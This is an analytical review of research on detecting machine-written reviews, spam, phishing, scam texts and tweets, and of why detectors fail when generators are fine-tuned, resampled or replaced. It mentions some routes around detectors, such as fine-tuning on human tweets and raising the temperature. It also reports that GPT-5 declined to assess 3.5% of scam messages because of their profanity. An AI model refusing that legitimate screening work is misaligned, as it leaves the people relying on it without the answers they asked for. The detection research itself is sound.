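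Gambetti and Han then ran the transformer on 131,266 reviews posted by ordinary users from 2021 onwards. It flagged 8.48% of them, and they conclude that up to that share were AI-generated fakes. Their test results imply a false-positive rate of about 4.2%, which would reduce the estimated share to 4.7%. Even this lower estimate assumes that the detector is as accurate on ordinary users' reviews as on those by elite users.

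There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. The detector was trained on fairly long elite and GPT-3 reviews, with the human ones averaging about 140 words. Gambetti and Han calculated reading times from character counts, and these times imply that the flagged Yelp reviews averaged only about 195 characters, compared with 355 for the others. The detector may partly have been flagging short reviews. The flagged reviews also had a slightly higher average perplexity than the rest (83 compared with 79), although machine-written text should normally be easier to predict and so have lower perplexity. At stricter thresholds, the flagged reviews did have the lower average, but the strictest threshold, 0.99, flagged only 0.10% of reviews.

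The flagged reviews gave higher ratings, 4.37 stars on average compared with 3.94, and came from users who had posted fewer reviews and photos. One might expect these traits in fakes, but they are weak evidence that the detector was right, because a happy customer who rarely uses Yelp and writes a short, positive review has them too.

### People and chatbots as judges

Meng and colleagues tested whether people and chatbots could recognise reviews from a more recent model. They mixed 25 real Amazon reviews with 25 that ChatGPT o1 had written from product details. They asked the model for varied lengths, slang, the occasional word in capitals and about five mistakes in every ten reviews, and suggested that it add memories of using the product.

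In the UK, 288 people judged all 50 reviews and were right 50.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and more confident people were no more accurate. Seven chatbots, including DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and ChatGPT o1 itself, judged each review three times. Their reported accuracy ranged from 36% to 50%.

| Judges | Human-written reviews called real | Machine-written reviews called real |
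|---|---:|---:|
| 288 people | 66% | 64% |
| Seven chatbots, on average | 83% | 91% |

Both groups tended to call reviews real, especially the chatbots. Grok-3 called every review real, and ChatGPT o1 recognised reviews it had written in only one of 75 attempts.

Meng and colleagues describe people's bias as scepticism and chatbots' bias as credulity. People were more likely to call a review fake the higher its star rating, which helped them with machine-written reviews and hurt them with real ones. The chatbots were more likely to judge longer reviews genuine, which made them more accurate on human-written reviews and less accurate on machine-written ones. A seller who wanted to fool people would therefore do better with a mildly critical review than with a glowing one, and a long review would be more likely to get past a chatbot.

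The paper's subtitle, which calls fake reviews indistinguishable "to humans and machines", is broader than the experiment supports, because the only machines it tested were general-purpose chatbots answering a plain question, not detectors built for the task. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that includes film reviews, also found that chatbots generally fail when asked only whether a text is machine-written, even if they wrote it themselves. They did much better when the prompt included context from the same kind of text or a description of its style.

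Purpose-built detectors have done far better on reviews. Pangram and GPTZero caught most of the short machine-written Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 audit, and Hao and colleagues' trained detector, published in 2026, was almost perfect on Yelp reviews. Software can therefore detect machine-written reviews even though people fail to recognise them.

We can't tell from these results how well such detectors would do on Meng and colleagues' reviews, because the prompts were different. In Epoch AI's tests, commercial detectors missed more text when models imitated a particular author, and telling models to add slang and typos might have a similar effect. Meng and colleagues have published their 50 reviews, so it would be easy to run a commercial detector on them, but the 25 human-written ones are far too few to measure a low false-positive rate.

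*C-ReD* also found that detectors trained only on its film reviews often did worse on other kinds of text than detectors trained on answers to questions, perhaps because reviews are so opinionated and stylised. A company that sells one detector for many kinds of text would need to train it on more than reviews.

### What vendors found on Amazon and eBay

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports a study by Pangram, which sells the detector it used. The company collected about 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products. The detector flagged 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-generated with high confidence. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others, and 10% gave one star, compared with 22% of the others.

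Spero gives no false-positive rate for these reviews, and the interpretation of the 3% depends heavily on that rate. The table corrects the 3% for several possible rates, using the same method as for other collections and assuming the detector catches 98% of machine-written reviews.

| False-positive rate | Human-written reviews among the 909 flagged | Machine-written share of all reviews |
|---:|---:|---:|
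| 0.01% | 3 | 3.1% |
| 0.5% | 146 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 294 | 2.1% |
| 1.9% | 563 | 1.2% |
| 3% | 900 | 0.03% |

The lowest rate comes from a later version of Pangram, tested on old web pages that were much longer than reviews. The 1.9% rate is Jabarian and Imas's figure for Amazon reviews of under 50 words, but their sample was so small that a single error may account for it. Pangram's developers could narrow this range considerably by running the same detector on Amazon reviews written before ChatGPT was released.

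Amazon had marked 93% of the flagged reviews as verified purchases. Spero concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust. This goes too far, because the badge was never meant to show who wrote the text. Many of these reviewers may have bought the product and asked a chatbot to help describe it, and others may be sellers' accomplices who bought it to review it. The study also omits the share of unflagged reviews that had the badge, so we can't tell whether flagged reviews were more or less likely to be verified.

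A platform deciding whether to remove a review or punish a seller needs to know whether a well-meaning customer wrote the review. Spero accepts that such customers may have written some of the flagged reviews, but argues that this doesn't matter because a review may describe the product inaccurately either way. The difference in star ratings doesn't show who wrote the flagged reviews. Sellers want five-star reviews, but satisfied customers also use chatbots, and a detector might wrongly flag bland praise more often than a detailed complaint.

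Originality.ai, another vendor, did include older reviews. In *Good News*, Lambert gives the share of reviews that Originality.ai's detector flagged each year on eBay and Lazada, a shopping site in South-East Asia.

| Year | eBay | Lazada |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 0.51% | – |
| 2019 | 0.92% | 0.73% |
| 2020 | 1.13% | 0.78% |
| 2021 | 0.90% | 0.93% |
| 2022 | 1.42% | 1.37% |
| 2023 | 1.46% | 1.95% |
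| 2024 | 2.65% | 3.72% |

Hardly anyone can have been posting machine-written reviews between 2018 and 2021, so nearly all the flags from those years are probably false positives, which suggests a false positive rate of 0.5% to 1.1% on eBay. Most of the flags from 2022 are also false positives, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. If the detector still flagged 1.4% of human-written reviews in 2024, the machine-written share on eBay that year would be about 1.3%, roughly half the published figure.

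The background rate more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released, so part of the later rise could also be drift. Lambert reports an increase of 419.6% since 2018, but that year had the lowest rate. The increase since 2022 is 87%. Lambert also says that the 2024 readings are in line with the company's stated false-positive rates, under 1% for one version of the detector and under 3% for another. The eBay reading of 2.65% fits the second version, but Lazada's 3.72% is above both rates.

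It is also unclear what people were reviewing. The method notes refer to reviews "on the eBay mobile app" and "on the Lazada app", so the reviews may be of the apps themselves rather than of products. If so, the background error would still be informative, but the 2024 figures would be of little use for understanding fake product reviews.

### Trustpilot before and after new models

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for the effects of language models without using a text detector. They reasoned that if people use language models to write fake reviews, a cheaper or better model should change the reviews that appear soon after its release. Their data from Trustpilot, a site where people review businesses, included 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024.

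Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience. About 60% of the reviews were verified. Lerman and colleagues picked ten dates on which OpenAI cut a price, released a model or did both, and compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after. They assumed that unverified reviews are much more likely to be machine-written, and used the verified ones to estimate what would have happened without OpenAI's changes. The estimates are based on the 2.8 million reviews posted in those two-week periods.

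The method is called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}})$$

Here $U$ is the average rating for unverified reviews and $V$ the average for verified ones. If $U$ fell from 3.50 to 3.47 stars while $V$ fell from 4.50 to 4.49, the effect would be −0.03 − (−0.01) = −0.02 stars. In practice, Lerman and colleagues used a regression that also accounts for lasting differences between companies and weekly changes that affect all reviews.

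| Events | Number | Average rating (stars) | One-star share (points) | Five-star share (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 10 | −0.017 | +0.34 | −0.46 |
| Price cuts only | 4 | −0.005 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| New models only | 4 | −0.032 | +0.70 | −0.86 |
| Both together | 2 | −0.011 | +0.20 | −0.34 |

The effects in the first and third rows are statistically significant at the 1% level, and the other two are not significant. The effects are small. Unverified reviews were already about one star lower than verified ones before the events. The regression counts a company's verified reviews on a given day as one observation and its unverified reviews as another, however many there are, so an effect of 0.34 points doesn't mean that 0.34% of all reviews changed.

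Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses use new language models to write fake bad reviews of competitors. They argue that a business is an obvious suspect when it is praised in a fake review, while a bad review could have come from any rival. They also suggest that a better model helps more with complaints than with generic praise, because a convincing complaint needs more detail.

### How well the Trustpilot result holds up

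Several checks support the basic finding. The ratings of verified and unverified reviews showed no sign of diverging in the week before the events. The gap then widened, most clearly three to five days afterwards, and narrowed again. The result also doesn't depend on a single date. For four of the ten events, at least one of the three rating measures changed significantly, with no sign of an earlier divergence. The paper used a 10% significance level for this check, so one or two such results could be due to chance.

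Other checks are less encouraging. If people had posted many extra machine-written complaints, the number of one-star reviews should have risen, but the estimated effect was slightly negative. That estimate is unreliable because the verified and unverified counts were already diverging before the events. The share of one-star reviews could therefore have grown because there were fewer five-star reviews, not because there were more one-star ones. Lerman and colleagues had also expected machine-written reviews to resemble one another, but unverified reviews didn't become more alike or longer.

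There was some evidence of bursts. After the new-model events, the chance that a company received between 20 and 99 unverified reviews in one day rose by about 0.01 percentage points relative to verified reviews. Such days are rare, making up about 0.1% of the observations.

It makes sense that price cuts had no effect, because the text was already almost free. At OpenAI's price in March 2023, the output for an average Trustpilot review of 33 words cost about a hundredth of a cent, too little for a discount to affect anyone's decision to post fake reviews.

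The effect of some new models is harder to explain. One of the clearest changes followed the release of o1-mini in September 2024. Its output cost 20 times as much as that of GPT-4o mini, which had come out two months earlier and could already write a good complaint, so it isn't obvious why someone writing fake reviews would have switched.

The gap could also reflect something else that happened in the same weeks. The regression removes changes that affect all reviews equally, but not those that affect only unverified ones. Its standard errors allow for correlation between reviews of the same company but not between companies, and an event that made unverified reviewers angrier across the whole site would affect thousands of companies at once. With only ten dates, a few such coincidences could affect the result. Repeating the analysis on many randomly chosen dates would show how often a similar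 gap appears when OpenAI has announced nothing.

Trustpilot's filter is another possible cause. The company removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and the data contain only those that remain. If the filter became better at removing fake five-star reviews after a new model appeared, the remaining reviews would look more negative. Lerman and colleagues reply that the effects were concentrated among the companies with the fewest and the most reviews and came in short bursts, which a general change in filtering would not easily explain. The argument is reasonable, but the effect on the average rating of the smaller companies was significant only at the 10% level.

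Even if new models caused the change, fraud may not be the reason. An unhappy customer who hears about a new version of ChatGPT might use it to write a complaint she had been putting off. Her review would be negative and unverified, but honest. The study has no information about who wrote the reviews or why.

The comparison also depends on new models having little or no effect on verified reviews. If honest customers with verified purchases also start using the models, the method subtracts any change the two groups share and underestimates the effect. The Amazon study suggests this is a real possibility, since nearly all the reviews it flagged were verified purchases, although Amazon and Trustpilot verify reviews differently.

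The study cannot show what share of reviews is machine-written, because it measures only changes around ten dates. If language models wrote 20% of unverified reviews both before and after a release, with the same mix of ratings, the estimated effect would be zero. The estimated effect also depends on how negative the additional reviews are, so a few one-star reviews could change the average rating as much as a larger number of three-star ones. Lerman and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound on AI activity, but this holds only if language models caused the change.

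## Spam, phishing and scam messages

An email filter can look for signs that a language model wrote a message or for signs that the sender means harm. Suppose an accountant gets an email that appears to come from her boss: "Are you at your desk? I need a supplier paid before noon." If a thief sent it, it is fraud whether he or a chatbot wrote it.

Machine-text detectors examine only the wording, but the best evidence of harm is often in the sender's address, the destination of a link, or a request for money or a password. *ChatSpamDetector* (2024) describes a system that used GPT-4 to look for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money by posing as someone they trust). The sender's address was the most important evidence. One email listed PayPal as its sender but used a Cyrillic letter that looks like a "p", and another used the name of a cryptocurrency company with an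 unrelated address. These clues would be the same whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* also suggests that machine wording is not the main danger. The researchers searched the web for information about 7,700 participants and had a language model write each of them a tailored email. People clicked on these emails almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails written by either people or a model.

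Mimecast, an email-security company, trained a machine-text detector to estimate how common AI writing is in email, and stresses that it was not looking for malicious messages.

### Who writes malicious email

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) examined how many emails already classed as malicious or unwanted were written by a language model. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks, studied hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Some were ordinary spam, and others were business email compromise (BEC), in which the attacker typically asks a senior person, such as a finance director, for a wire transfer (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*).

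Hao, Tran and colleagues ran three detectors on the emails. They measured false positives on emails from before ChatGPT's release, and missed machine text on a varied set of malicious emails they generated. All three detectors showed a steady rise in machine-written email after ChatGPT came out. Using the most precise detector, the team estimated that language models had written at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC) emails by April 2025. Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* gives 51% as the share of all malicious and spam emails, but the figure applies only to spam.

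The estimates are lower bounds because a very precise detector flags few human-written emails but usually misses some machine-written ones. The table shows what the true machine-written shares would be at several assumed error rates if the detector flagged exactly 51% of the spam and 14% of the BEC emails. It uses the same correction as for reviews and web pages.

| False-positive rate | Spam, if it catches 100% | Spam, if it catches 80% | BEC, if it catches 100% | BEC, if it catches 80% |
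|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 51% | 64% | 14% | 17.5% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 63% | 13% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 48% | 61% | 9.5% | 12% |

The lower bound is more reliable for spam than for BEC. If 14% of BEC emails are machine-written, there are about six human-written emails for each machine-written one, so 14% is a true lower bound only if the detector's miss rate is at least six times its false-positive rate. For spam, the two rates only have to be about equal. Any drift in human writing since 2022 would also matter more for the BEC figure, because it is smaller.

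A lower bound doesn't show that the rest of the emails are human-written. CybersecAsia quotes Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors, as saying that people still write the "vast majority" of BEC emails. He may well be right, but that depends on how many machine-written emails the detector misses. If it caught only a quarter of them and flagged no human-written emails, the true machine-written share would be 56%. The emails the team generated give some idea of the miss rate, but real attackers may use different prompts, and a BEC email can be as short as the one to the accountant.

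### Spam that the filter missed

The study covers only email that Barracuda had caught, so it can't show how much machine-written email reached people's inboxes. Suppose people and language models each write 1,000 spam emails, and a filter catches 95% of the human-written ones and 90% of the machine-written ones. Machine-written emails would make up 49% of the spam it caught (900 of 1,850) but 67% of the spam it missed (100 of 150). If the filter were better at catching machine-written spam than human-written spam, machine-written emails would make up a smaller share of the spam it missed than of the spam it caught.

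Changes in the filter can also affect the trend. If Barracuda got better at catching well-written spam during 2024, the machine-written share of the spam it caught would rise even if spammers had changed nothing. This probably doesn't explain most of the rise to 51%, but it could explain part of it.

The 51% figure is also a share of emails, not of spammers. If ten operations each sent 5,000 machine-written emails and ninety each sent 500 human-written ones, 53% of the emails would be machine-written, but only 10% of the operations would be using a model. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes the 51% as a share of "all spam emails", but the data came from one company. Most recipients in the data were in countries where English is widely spoken, and spam in other languages could be quite different.

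Nor does the study show what share of machine-written email is malicious, since that would require a comparison with legitimate mail.

### Polishing and rewording

Hao, Tran and colleagues found evidence that attackers use language models to polish their emails and produce several versions of the same message. According to Barracuda, the machine-written emails used more formal and sophisticated language than the human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors. Both kinds conveyed about the same sense of urgency. Wei Hao, the lead author, concludes in Wang's article that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing rather than to change their strategies.

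The finding about urgency is more informative than the one about grammar. The team did not know for certain which emails were machine-written, so they compared emails that a detector had flagged with those it had not. Detectors tend to flag fluent, formal text, so the flagged emails would probably have been more formal even if people had written all of them. There is less reason to expect a detector to flag emails for being urgent. Good grammar is also a poor sign of bad intent, because honest people writing in a second language use the same tools, as Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) points out.

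Barracuda suggests that the polished language helps emails get past filters. This is plausible, but emails that a filter caught can't show it. The company also thinks that attackers are comparing different wordings, as advertisers do, to see which get past defences and attract the most clicks. Its examples are spam emails with the same message in slightly different words. But attackers might also vary the wording because mail servers look for many identical messages arriving at once. Showing that attackers were testing their wording would require evidence that they sent more of the versions that had worked.

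### Classifiers trained on machine-written phishing

*Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (Eze and Shamir, 2024) starts from the use of email variants to avoid filters that detect duplicates. Eze and Shamir generated 865 phishing emails with the DeepAI service, because ChatGPT and other chatbots had refused to write them. They then trained classifiers to separate these emails from three older collections: internal emails from the energy company Enron, the Ling-Spam collection of ordinary and spam emails, and "Nigerian" scam emails, which promise a share of a large sum of money.

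The best single classifier used word frequencies and was right 99.3% of the time. Another used 297 measures of style and was right 98% of the time. The table gives the averages for some of the most useful measures.

| Feature | Machine-written phishing | Enron | Ling-Spam | Nigerian scams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Words per sentence | 8.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 16.6 |
| Letters per word | 5.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
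| Numbers, as a share of words | 0.4% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Past-tense verbs | 0.05% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Word variety | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Much of this could reflect what the emails are about. In a random sample of 100 of the machine-written emails, 48 asked the reader to update or verify an account and 36 reported suspicious activity. A person writing "please verify your account within 48 hours" would also use few past-tense verbs, because the message doesn't describe past events. The machine-written emails also averaged only 545 characters, and short texts tend to have higher word variety.

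Eze and Shamir had no human-written account warnings or honest machine-written emails, so they could not test whether the classifiers recognised machine writing or just account warnings. They acknowledge that other kinds of email might fool the classifiers, and recommend using the classifiers to warn people rather than to delete messages.

*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (Opara, Modesti and Golightly, 2025) used 60 stylistic features and reached 96% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99. These figures are quite uncertain because the dataset had only 63 phishing emails, all from GPT-4o. One of the most useful features was the number of imperative verbs, such as "click" and "verify". These verbs reflect the email's purpose rather than its author, and a bank's genuine security notice may contain them too.

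In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect phishing emails, whether a person or a language model wrote them. The training set had 24,000 phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and 96,000 legitimate Enron emails. They tested the classifiers on 4,491 phishing emails from 2015 to 2024 and another 22,458 Enron emails. The classifier with the highest F1 score, a small neural network, caught 93% of the phishing emails, and 77% of the emails it flagged were phishing.

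These results imply that the classifier flagged about 5.5% of the legitimate emails. If 1% of incoming email were phishing, its precision would fall from 77% to about 15%. It may flag a larger share of legitimate emails in a modern inbox, because all those in the test came from one company and were written no later than 2002. Kulal and colleagues also replaced every link with the same placeholder, so the classifier could tell that an email had a link but not where it led. They tested only 88 machine-written phishing emails, 43 from ChatGPT and 45 from Llama, too few to show how well the method works on such emails in general.

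The main innovation in one study of phishing detection was to correct spelling and separate words that had run together before a neural network classified each email. This helps when an attacker writes "acc0unt l0cked" to avoid a filter. In one test, a program altered 435 phishing emails that the network had recognised, and the network then classified 412 of them as legitimate. After the spelling correction, it recognised 366 of those 412 again.

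However, correcting the spelling doesn't change an email that a language model has reworded in perfect English. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on machine-written phishing, reports an F1 score of only 0.38 for a classifier on paraphrased phishing emails.

### Asking a language model to judge intent

Instead of training a classifier, an investigator can ask a general-purpose language model whether an email is phishing. The answer can be based on what the sender wants and whether the address and links make sense, without identifying who wrote the text.

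Heiding (2026) reports in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails in the larger of two tests, with no false positives. Models did significantly better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was, and asking about suspicion did not increase false positives.

The larger test had 381 emails. Even if nearly all of them had been legitimate, finding no false positives could only show, by the rule of three, that the false-positive rate was below about 0.8%. The test is encouraging, but a company that handles a million emails a day would need a far larger one.

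Models may also give different answers to the same question. Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same emails and prompts six times. ChatGPT processed every email, but its scores and categories varied a lot between runs. Copilot was accurate and consistent on the emails it processed, but it didn't process all of them. Gemini sometimes returned partial or malformed answers. A single run could therefore give an unusually good or bad result.

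*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) offers a better test of whether a model can identify intent. A language model wrote all 23,100 of its phishing, spam and legitimate emails, so a filter can't do well by flagging machine-written text. The paper also tests models on the text alone and then with the links, sender and attachments added, which shows how much the extra evidence helps.

### How Yahoo, Gmail and Outlook handled machine-written email

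Opara, Modesti and Golightly also sent their 63 phishing emails to accounts at three large email providers. According to Teesside University's summary of the study, Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook let 96% through. When they sent legitimate machine-written emails, Outlook let all of them through, but Yahoo marked 58% to 66% as spam.

Yahoo's filter blocked a very high share of the phishing emails but also most of the legitimate ones, so much of its success may have come from blocking almost everything the researchers sent. Outlook's filter let nearly everything through. The share of phishing blocked exceeded the share of legitimate mail blocked by about 24 to 32 percentage points for Yahoo and 4 for Outlook.

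Yahoo's filter may have blocked the emails because the sender was new and had no history, or because the messages were similar to each other, so the result doesn't show that machine wording caused the blocking. The researchers could test this by sending human-written legitimate emails from the same addresses. If Yahoo blocked 60% of those as well, the machine wording would have had little effect.

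The university concludes that current filters avoid false positives but are less secure as a result. This fits Outlook but not Yahoo. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 63 phishing emails, but the difference between Yahoo and the other two is too large to be due to chance.

### Text-message scams

Scam text messages are harder to study than emails because phone companies don't publish them and many apps encrypt them. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) used screenshots that people posted in four Reddit communities about scams. They extracted the text with software and joined messages from the same conversation, which gave them 175,430 exchanges from June 2020 to December 2025.

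Some scam messages try to get people to click a link, while others try to start a conversation. A fake delivery notice usually has a link and follows a script. In one large group of delivery scams, the messages had an average similarity of 96%. A romance scam may begin with a friendly greeting and continue for weeks as the scammer adapts to each reply. Messages that closely follow a template made up less than 5% of the messages studied.

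Lu and Butler asked four language models to label each text "SCAM" or "NOT SCAM". They also tested the models on Topical Chat, a large collection of harmless conversations. LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and flagging 0.5% of the harmless conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Mistral Fraud, a model trained specifically to detect fraud, flagged 60.2% of the harmless conversations. If 1% of messages were scams, LLaMA 3.3's precision would be about 65%, and Mistral Fraud's would be below 2% even if it caught every scam.

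The 0.5% would probably be higher on a real phone, because Topical Chat consists of conversations and doesn't test whether a model would flag a genuine delivery notice or bank alert. The models could also miss more scams in practice. Some of the Reddit texts contain a long exchange, but a filter has to decide after the first message or two to protect people. All the models had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams, which might begin with "Hi, is this Anna?", because an honest person who had mistyped a number could send the same text.

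GPT-5 also refused to evaluate 6,149 of the scam exchanges, or 3.5%, because they contained profanity or other content that its provider blocks. Lu and Butler point out that scammers could add swear words to avoid a verdict. A filter could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but it would also flag messages between friends who swear at each other.

Checking links was not a reliable alternative. The researchers looked up 31,288 links from the messages on VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of more than 70 antivirus tools. Nobody had submitted 22,344 of them for analysis, and no tool had flagged 5,729 of the other 8,944 as malicious. At least one tool had therefore flagged only about 10% of the links, although all of them came from messages in the scam collection.

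Scams that start a conversation rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became widely available. Lu and Butler suggest that scammers may be using language models, but say they can't distinguish machine-written messages from human-written ones or measure how much models contributed. Ready-made phishing kits became more common over the same period, and some of the increase in scams may come from more people reporting them on Reddit.

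Their collection could help answer the question because it includes scam texts from more than two years before ChatGPT's release, which an investigator could use as a baseline for a machine-text detector. The longer exchanges would be the most useful. The investigator would also have to deal with mistakes in the text extraction, which was just over 85% accurate in the researchers' manual check. A scoring model gives misread words a low probability, so these mistakes could make machine-written messages look human.

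## What happens when the generator changes

A detector can become less accurate even when nobody is trying to evade it. For example, a company may release a new model, a bot operator may change a setting that controls how a model picks words, or a marketing firm may train a model on old tweets so that its posts sound less like press releases. These ordinary changes can reduce accuracy as much as deliberate evasion, a separate problem in which someone rewrites text until a particular detector passes it as human. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found in *Hitting a Moving Target* that Pangram caught 96% of ordinary machine-written abstracts but only 27% of abstracts rewritten to evade it.

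### Generators fine-tuned on tweets

Dawkins and colleagues studied what happens when someone fine-tunes a generator to match a site's style. They collected 1,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on each of 11 controversial topics, such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They generated 505,159 posts on the same topics, using two OpenAI models, two Meta models and fine-tuned versions of all four. Some posts were paraphrases of human tweets, as in MultiSocial. For a more realistic test, they had GPT-4o summarise the topic and stance of each human tweet, then had a model write a new tweet from the summary alone.

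The fine-tuning used 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019 and cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. It was meant only to make the posts sound like Twitter, not to evade detectors. The table shows the share of correct answers for tweets written from summaries, with the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets in the last column. Random guessing would give the three detectors a score of 50%.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
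|---|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa detector trained on the same generator's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, default threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The RoBERTa detector was trained under the best possible conditions, on labelled tweets from the same model it had to detect. GPTZero had no such training, and its accuracy fell to chance. The 250 people in the study were not much better than chance.

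Fine-tuning removed most of the obvious differences between the model's tweets and human ones. Dawkins and colleagues measured each difference by comparing pairs of tweets, one by the model and one by a person. For each feature, they took the share of pairs in which the model's tweet had more of it and subtracted the share in which the person's tweet had more.

| Feature | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
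|---|---:|---:|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

These values convert directly to AUCs. A detector that only counted emojis would have an AUC of 0.96 on GPT-4o's tweets and 0.53 on those of the fine-tuned version. Hashtags are the exception, since the fine-tuned model used fewer of them than people did. It may have learned this from tweets on random topics, whereas people arguing about Brexit or #MeToo use many hashtags. Counting hashtags would give an AUC of about 0.65, so part of the RoBERTa detector's remaining accuracy could come from this mismatch in topics, which a more careful operator would avoid.

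### Why a similar model was not a good enough substitute

An investigator can't usually get hold of a bot operator's private model, but could fine-tune a similar one and train a detector on its output. Dawkins and colleagues tried this under very favourable conditions. Their substitute started from the same model as the generator and learned from the same source of tweets, but from 800 of them instead of 2,000. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa detectors trained on different models' output. (These are separate runs, so the figure for GPT-4o differs slightly from the one above.)

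| Generator, fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | Detector trained on its own output | On the substitute's output | On the unmodified model's output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82.4% | 74.9% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.1% | 71.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.5% | 67.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 69.4% | 50.5% |

Dawkins and colleagues conclude that a closely related model is not a workable replacement. That is a little harsh, because the substitute closed at least 70% of the gap between the first and last columns. But a real investigator would probably do worse, because they wouldn't know which tweets or prompts the operator had used.

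The shortfall probably occurs because fine-tuning removes traits that unmodified models' tweets share, such as added emojis. With these shared traits, a detector trained on one unmodified model can recognise another. For example, a detector trained on GPT-4o-mini's tweets was right 99.6% of the time on GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning leaves smaller quirks that depend on the particular training run, so a detector trained on one fine-tuned model will find only some of the same quirks in another's tweets.

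Training-free detectors had a similar problem when they used the substitute as the scoring model. When the generator was the smallest Llama fine-tuned on 800 tweets, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.82 using that same model for scoring, 0.72 using the unmodified Llama and 0.69 using a version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets. When the generator was GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, no scoring model gave an AUC above 0.54.

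### Decoding settings

Changing how the program picks words from a model's predictions can reverse a detector's scores, even if the model stays the same. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had a small Llama model write counterparts to 2,000 human texts of 11 kinds, under each of 37 settings. The settings included different temperatures and a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once the text has used them. The table shows some of the AUCs.

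| Setting | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Repetition penalty 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

An AUC of 0.02 means that Binoculars still separated human and machine text almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Both detectors rely on machine text being unsurprising, and at these settings it was far more surprising than human text. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to catch text that is too surprising. This wouldn't help Fast-DetectGPT at a repetition penalty of 1.05, where its scores for human and machine text overlapped almost completely.

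The most dramatic results matter less in practice, because much of the text generated at high temperatures was nonsense. At a temperature of 1.1, the text had a perplexity of 612, compared with 14 for the human texts. The generator was also a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Chatbots tend to give their likeliest next word a higher probability, so a small rise in temperature would probably change their text less. The results at settings that gave about the same word variety as human text are a better guide. At three of these settings, Binoculars had AUCs of 0.77, 0.87 and 0.92, well below its usual results on long texts.

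Trained detectors also depended on the sampling settings, but more varied training data largely fixed this. A RoBERTa detector trained on low-temperature text was right 95% of the time on similar text and 63% on high-temperature text. When Dubois and colleagues trained it on a mixture of all the settings, it reached at least 95% on each. The mixture varied only the machine text, however, and the detector's average accuracy dropped to 72% when they replaced the human test texts with news articles from a different source.

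### How detectors age

Detectors don't get worse gradually as new models come out. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used 23 model versions to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released these versions between June 2023 and August 2026. The researchers then trained RoBERTa detectors on text from different versions and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

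Detectors trained on the same version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. For the other two, they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23.

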